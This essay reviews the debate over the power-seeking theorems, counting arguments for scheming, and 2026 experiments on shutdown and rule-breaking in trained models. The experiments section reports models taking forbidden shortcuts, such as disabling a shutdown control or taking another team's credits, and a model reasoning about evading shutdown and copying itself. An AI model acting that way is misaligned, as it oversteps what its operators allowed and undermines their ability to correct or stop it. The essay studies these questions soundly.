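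Whether the repair works for a given system depends on how the system is trained. Suppose a network in the small world from the first section initially chooses shutdown 999 times in 1,000 and trains for 100 attempts under the update rule above. If all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, each visit to shutdown makes shutdown more likely. In at least nine training runs out of ten, the network never reaches the junction, so the rewards beyond it have no effect. Swapping them with the reward for shutdown doesn't change what the network learns to choose, so the training isn't retargetable.

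Turner had recognised such cases. He wrote that the reinforcement learning methods of the time would not reliably produce agents that seek power in the real world, because the agents would never reach or reason about the relevant situations. He also noted that imitation learning, in which a system copies examples of behaviour, is biased towards the ordinary behaviour in those examples and cannot be redirected by changing a utility function. He proposed using simulated environments to test how retargetable training processes are.

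### "Practically irrelevant" and "irrelevant counting arguments"

On 16 May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the post in which he had introduced the theorems to other alignment researchers. He called the post beautiful, "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward functions do, and he expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed his 2022 essay. He said the sequel treated reward functions more realistically.

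Turner was harsher in 2024, when he wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that the idea of AI systems as reward maximisers had led him to misspend "thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". In a footnote he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers on them, the original paper and the sequel.

Turner mainly criticized an argument in Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training so that it can later pursue goals of its own. Carlsmith reasoned that an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help it achieve that goal later. In this sense, he argued, there are "more" schemers that earn high reward, so, "other things equal", we should expect training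 to select one.

Turner quoted at length from a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who applied the same reasoning to overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples but fails on new ones. A network must compute something fairly specific to succeed on new examples, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on them, so there are "more" possible networks that overfit. By this reasoning, we should expect training to select one of those, but trained networks often generalise well.

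Belrose and Pope gave the example of a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. Of all the functions that answer every training problem correctly, only about one in 20,000 gives the right answer to any particular new problem. The share that gets more than half of the new problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Counting functions therefore suggests that virtually every network should fail on new problems, but the networks in an experiment by Caballero and colleagues generalised.

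The analogy shows that "most functions have this property" does not imply "training will probably produce it". Turner acknowledged that it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. He suggested that a better argument would require estimating how much of the space of possible network weights produces schemers, which is much harder than counting functions.

By Turner's account, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed that counting functions is invalid. But Hubinger said that his own arguments had always counted settings of a network's weights or relied on the Solomonoff prior, which gives more probability to outputs that short programs can produce. Turner replied that nobody understands the space of network weights well enough for such a count, as Hubinger had agreed, and that the Solomonoff prior has even less to do with neural networks, which leaves no sound counting argument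 for or against scheming.

Some commenters thought that Turner had concluded too much from this. He had written that without the counting argument, the probability of scheming "plummets". One commenter replied that the argument had contributed almost nothing to his worries, which came from a vaguer intuition that scheming would help with a large class of goals. Another asked why Turner considered scheming so implausible, since refuting an argument for it doesn't give a reason against it. A third agreed that scheming was unlikely in the systems Turner had in mind but put the chance nearer 5 per cent than 0.1 per cent, which he found "hardly hugely reassuring".

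In his July 2024 essay, Carlsmith also expresses doubts about arguments from "most motivational systems," so he is closer to Turner on the general point than he seems in the passage from *Scheming AIs*.

The overfitting analogy is a stronger argument against using the optimal-policy theorems as a forecast than against the retargetability theorems. Belrose and Pope object that training does not pick evenly from all the functions that fit the data. The retargetability theorems don't assume that it does, because they concern how what a training process actually produces changes when the reward changes. They can still be irrelevant in practice if real training isn't retargetable in the required way, or if developers choose rewards from the minority that do not lead to power-seeking.

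### What Turner kept

Turner has never withdrawn the proofs. In his note on the exchange with Ngo, he wrote that the theorems still have interesting implications for "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology". By this he meant an agent that represents possible outcomes in its own terms, ranks them and plans accordingly. The 24 arrangements in the small world would then be possible rankings inside the agent, however training produced them, and 18 of them would favour the junction. When announcing the retargetability paper, he had similarly described it as informative about the default incentives of agents that "care about things", such as how many diamonds or paperclips a decision leads to. He had also argued that the reasoning applies even if such an agent doesn't know about every option, as long as the power-seeking plans it knows how to carry out contain copies of the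 plans that involve no power-seeking.

Turner doubts that trained agents generally have a single ranking of this kind. Under shard theory, which he developed with Pope from 2022, a trained network has many goals that become active in different situations. People, for example, tend to care more about people they can see. A commenter on the 2024 post said that an agent that plans may be maximising a learned measure of value that includes being helpful or following rules. But training on short-term rewards could also produce a measure that gives weight to long-term outcomes, and either way the agent's motives become harder to predict.

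In the 2024 post, Turner also limited his optimism to language models that learn mainly by predicting text and then receive a modest amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers supply the reward. By his own earlier reasoning, the text-prediction stage should be hard to retarget because it is a form of imitation. He explicitly excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be agentic, and he worried that people would build such systems and give them large-scale projects.

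A commenter asked about an AI trained for a very long time with rewards for achieving outcomes, until it learns to pursue outcomes in many different circumstances. Turner replied that this "could be a very bad idea". If you train for agency, he wrote, "you might well get agency, and that agency might be broadly scoped". But he didn't think it was obvious that this would lead to catastrophe by default.

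On his website, Turner now introduces the series of posts behind the theorems by warning that many of them treat reward functions as specifying goals, and he adds, "This is wrong". He has also said that he is proud of the first paper and considers it well written within its scope. In September 2024 he added that he was less pessimistic about the technical side of alignment, and that most of the risk he still saw came from misuse.

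## What a forecast about trained AI needs beyond the theorems

The theorems compare rearrangements of goals inside a model. A forecast is about particular AI systems that companies will train and put to work among people. To get from "most goals favour keeping options open" to "advanced AI will probably take power from humans", we need at least four more premises:

1. Trained agents choose actions by their effect on outcomes.
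2. The goals that training produces are spread widely enough for facts about most goals to be informative.
3. The real world has the structure that the theorems require.
4. Keeping options open amounts to taking power from humans.

If one of these is false, the forecast could still come true, but the theorems would give us little reason to expect it.

### Choosing by outcomes

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised the usual argument that training will lead AI to seek power in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. As he describes it, developers train an AI on many different tasks, power helps with all of them, and so the AI learns to seek power in general. He calls this "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that people mistake for proof. In his view, it assumes that an AI pursues one narrow goal and judges everything by its consequences.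 Anthropic's research suggests instead that models absorb many humanlike characters, or personas, from the text they first learn to predict, and that later training mostly selects among them. Later training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model need not work out a method from the goal alone.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the complaint about narrow goals a straw man. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop the argument, as saying that a superintelligence that wants a hundred things is as dangerous as one that wants only paperclips. Writers use a single goal because it is easier to explain. Yudkowsky's point answers the complaint, and it also applies to the theorems, because a reward function can combine any number of concerns.

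The theorems don't answer Amodei's point about means. A programming agent might understand that seizing more computers would improve its chances of finishing a program, and still only write the program, because training shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the chance that the code gets written. Mowshowitz expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over" such habits and act almost optimally. He adds that an AI guided by virtues or rules would also see reasons to become more powerful. These are predictions about how minds develop, which the theorems can't support because they start with an agent that already ranks outcomes.

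Thorstad (2024) raises a related objection, the "wise fool problem", in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The theorems are supposed to apply to an AI clever enough to overpower humanity, yet they model it with tools from simple reinforcement learning. Like Turner, he warns against inferring an AI's goals from its reward function. But a complicated mind can still plan towards outcomes, as human minds do. The premise that an AI plans this way is most plausible for systems that developers deliberately train to get results in long projects.

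Amodei still worries about AI because he expects some of the strange behaviour that training produces to be coherent and persistent, and some of it to be destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or have a power-hungry personality. Neither danger requires the AI to work out that power is useful, so neither depends on the theorems.

### Which goals training produces

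In his 2026 paper on instrumental convergence, Thorstad argues that swapping the values an agent assigns to its options tells us little about what it will do, or even about what it could easily have done. In his example, you value helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100, and you would rob her if the numbers were swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the share of arrangements of values that favour a crime, but hardly changes the chance that you will commit one. In his 2024 paper, he also objected that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, and so show at most that designers need to use some judgement.

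The small world from the first section gives an idea of how strongly training would have to favour shutdown. Three times as many arrangements favour the junction as favour shutdown. If training made each shutdown-favouring arrangement 27 times as likely as each of the others, the agent would choose shutdown nine times in ten. With a thousand end states beyond the junction instead of three, the factor would have to be 9,000 for the same result. A single lesson, such as "stop when people ask you to", could achieve this by ruling out all thousand alternatives at once. The difficulty is that an AI that has learned the lesson in training may not apply it in new situations.

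Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the retargetability theorems to this problem. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, when an agent was trained on the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit its behaviour. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

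Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a situation it never met in training, where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down earns a reward *x* once. Carrying on lets the agent reach a state that it can visit again and again, earning a reward *y* each time. Let *V* be the expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less. If the agent is patient enough, *V* is greater than 1. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping the two rewards makes carrying on better:

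$$x\ge Vy\;\Rightarrow\;Vx>y\qquad(x>0,\;y\ge 0,\;V>1)$$

The agent visited neither state in training, so Krakovna and Kramar reason that the swapped goal fits its training equally well. With *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n*+1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, ignoring ties. Turner found the same bound for optimal policies.

They list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal.
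- Training picks this goal at random from the compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The agent is patient.
- The agent cannot get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

The assumption about negative rewards matters because shutting down could be the agent's best choice if every further step in operation gave it a negative reward. The proof also seems to need a condition that isn't on the list. If the agent could have reached one of the unfamiliar states during training but never did, a swap that put a large reward on that state could make its training behaviour suboptimal, so the new goal would no longer be training-compatible.

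Thorstad mainly objects to the assumption that goals are chosen at random. In a second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he imagines a person who comes across an unattended albino snake. They have never been in exactly this situation, but if they have learned not to steal, they will leave the snake alone. If every goal compatible with their past were equally likely, they would be at least as likely to steal it as to leave it. He argues that modern AI systems also learn general ideas, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases.

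This is a strong objection to the assumption as stated, and CoinRun supports it in one respect. The agent there learned a simple rule, to go to the end of the level, rather than an arbitrary rearrangement of rewards. But the rule was wrong, so CoinRun also shows that training can leave an agent with an unintended goal that developers notice only when circumstances change.

Thorstad accepts that this happens, but replies that no known example comes close to the degree of error needed for an AI to disempower humanity, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. He told the language model GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that GPT-4o could identify what was wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence about what a more capable system would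 do.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo and colleagues argue that a schemer's good behaviour would earn high reward, so training would reinforce the goals behind it. This explains how a bad goal could survive training once an AI has it, but neither this argument nor the theorems show that such goals are common to begin with.

### The structure of the world

Ofer's objections showed that randomness can break the symmetries the theorems need. Thorstad argues that the results also depend on how a modeller divides the world into states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. With nine separate dream states in place of shutdown in the small world, entering Dreamland would be best for three-quarters of the arrangements.

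Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner with two options. He could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers have an easy way to make them harmless. Or he could say that a sophisticated agent would see all the dream states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. An AI that wants paperclips in the outside world has no reason to enter Dreamland, so Dreamland isn't a convincing safety measure. For the same reason, the example is a good objection to counting, because the number of states matters only if they differ in ways the agent cares about.

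*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) offers a more general model, which can handle randomness. An agent moves through a decision tree, where it chooses the next step at some points and chance determines it at others, until it reaches a final outcome. The agent chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility. Its power at any point in the tree depends on which lotteries (sets of probabilities over the outcomes) it can bring about.

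Tarsney represents our ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing its utilities at random. The draw treats all outcomes alike and rules out no set of utilities in advance, except that it makes the agent almost certain to care about something. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept a small enough risk to get there.

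Both results follow from the fact that an agent can't do worse by having extra lotteries to choose from, and neither relies on swapping outcomes. They support the idea that survival is useful, provided that a surviving agent could still bring about whatever would have happened without it. But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney extends his approach to some of these cases by reintroducing swaps, but he proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

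His proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, with the rest at about 8 per cent each. An agent that likes nine outcomes and hates one will choose the first position, to rule out the bad outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second, which raises its chance of success from 11 to 25 per cent. We can't say which position gives more power in a predictive sense without knowing something about the agent's goals.

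Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents pursue power by default, but that it may not help much with prediction. The claim is most useful when an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It may be of little use in a world of many competing agents where seeking power requires sacrifices and carries risks. Carlsmith reached a similar view in his 2024 essay, where much depended on how easy a takeover would be. Tarsney's model makes weaker assumptions about the environment, but it still draws the agent's goals at random, and he doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

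### From options to power over people

An AI that wants to keep its options open may not want to rule anyone. Thorstad notes that an agent could seek POWER, in Turner's sense, to help humanity or save the whales. He also accuses Turner and his co-authors of shifting the premise. Their results bear most directly on whether an AI that was already trying to disempower people would resist being switched off. The forecast needs a reason to think that AI systems would try to disempower people, and would go far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might reduce an AI's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

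Tarsney agrees that one agent can have power without taking it from another. He gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would go along with anyone's suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. But he thinks that when agents want different things and refuse to give way, power must be at least partly zero-sum.

If an AI prevents its operators from turning it off, they lose a power they had, but that is much less than losing control of the world. How much further the AI would go depends on how badly its goals conflict with theirs and how hard it would be to overcome them, and the theorems measure neither.

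### What experiments have found

Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim, and researchers have begun to look for signs of it in trained models. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models on seven realistic office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or disabling a shutdown control. Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

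Whether the models used the shortcut depended most on whether the official procedure worked. When it worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, the models used the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the number rose to 37. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. In one of the blocked tasks, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team to keep a service running, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

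The researchers also found that when the rules allowed the shortcut, making it useless for the task cut its use by 7.6 percentage points. This suggests that the models took it partly because it helped.

A model that breaks a rule to finish its task may be giving the task too much weight, misjudging which instruction takes priority, or repeating a pattern from its training, rather than seeking power. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, reminding them of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4, so at least some of the behaviour depended on how prominent the rule was. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests, and they say the behaviour does not by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis.

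In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B-Think at 16 points in its training, using the same 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown and copying itself. Another AI model judged whether each answer showed this kind of reasoning. The share that did was 25.0 per cent after the model had learned from example answers. It rose to 46.1 per cent early in a later stage, which rewarded correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, and then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end.

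More reinforcement learning did not steadily produce more of this reasoning, at least in this model. The exact figures are less certain, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of answers at the peak, though on 88 per cent at the end. The researchers tested whether the harmful wording of some prompts explained the pattern and found it did not. But they also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so if the model learned to reason at greater length during training, some later answers may have been cut off before the relevant part. What a model writes about shutdown may also differ from what it would do.

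Both experiments test the broader hypothesis that trained models behave in these ways. They don't test the theorems, which concern what happens when the goals change and the environment stays the same, because the researchers varied the circumstances or the stage of training instead. To test the retargetability theorems, researchers could train many agents in the same environment, rearranging the rewards for each one, and count how many learn to keep their options open.
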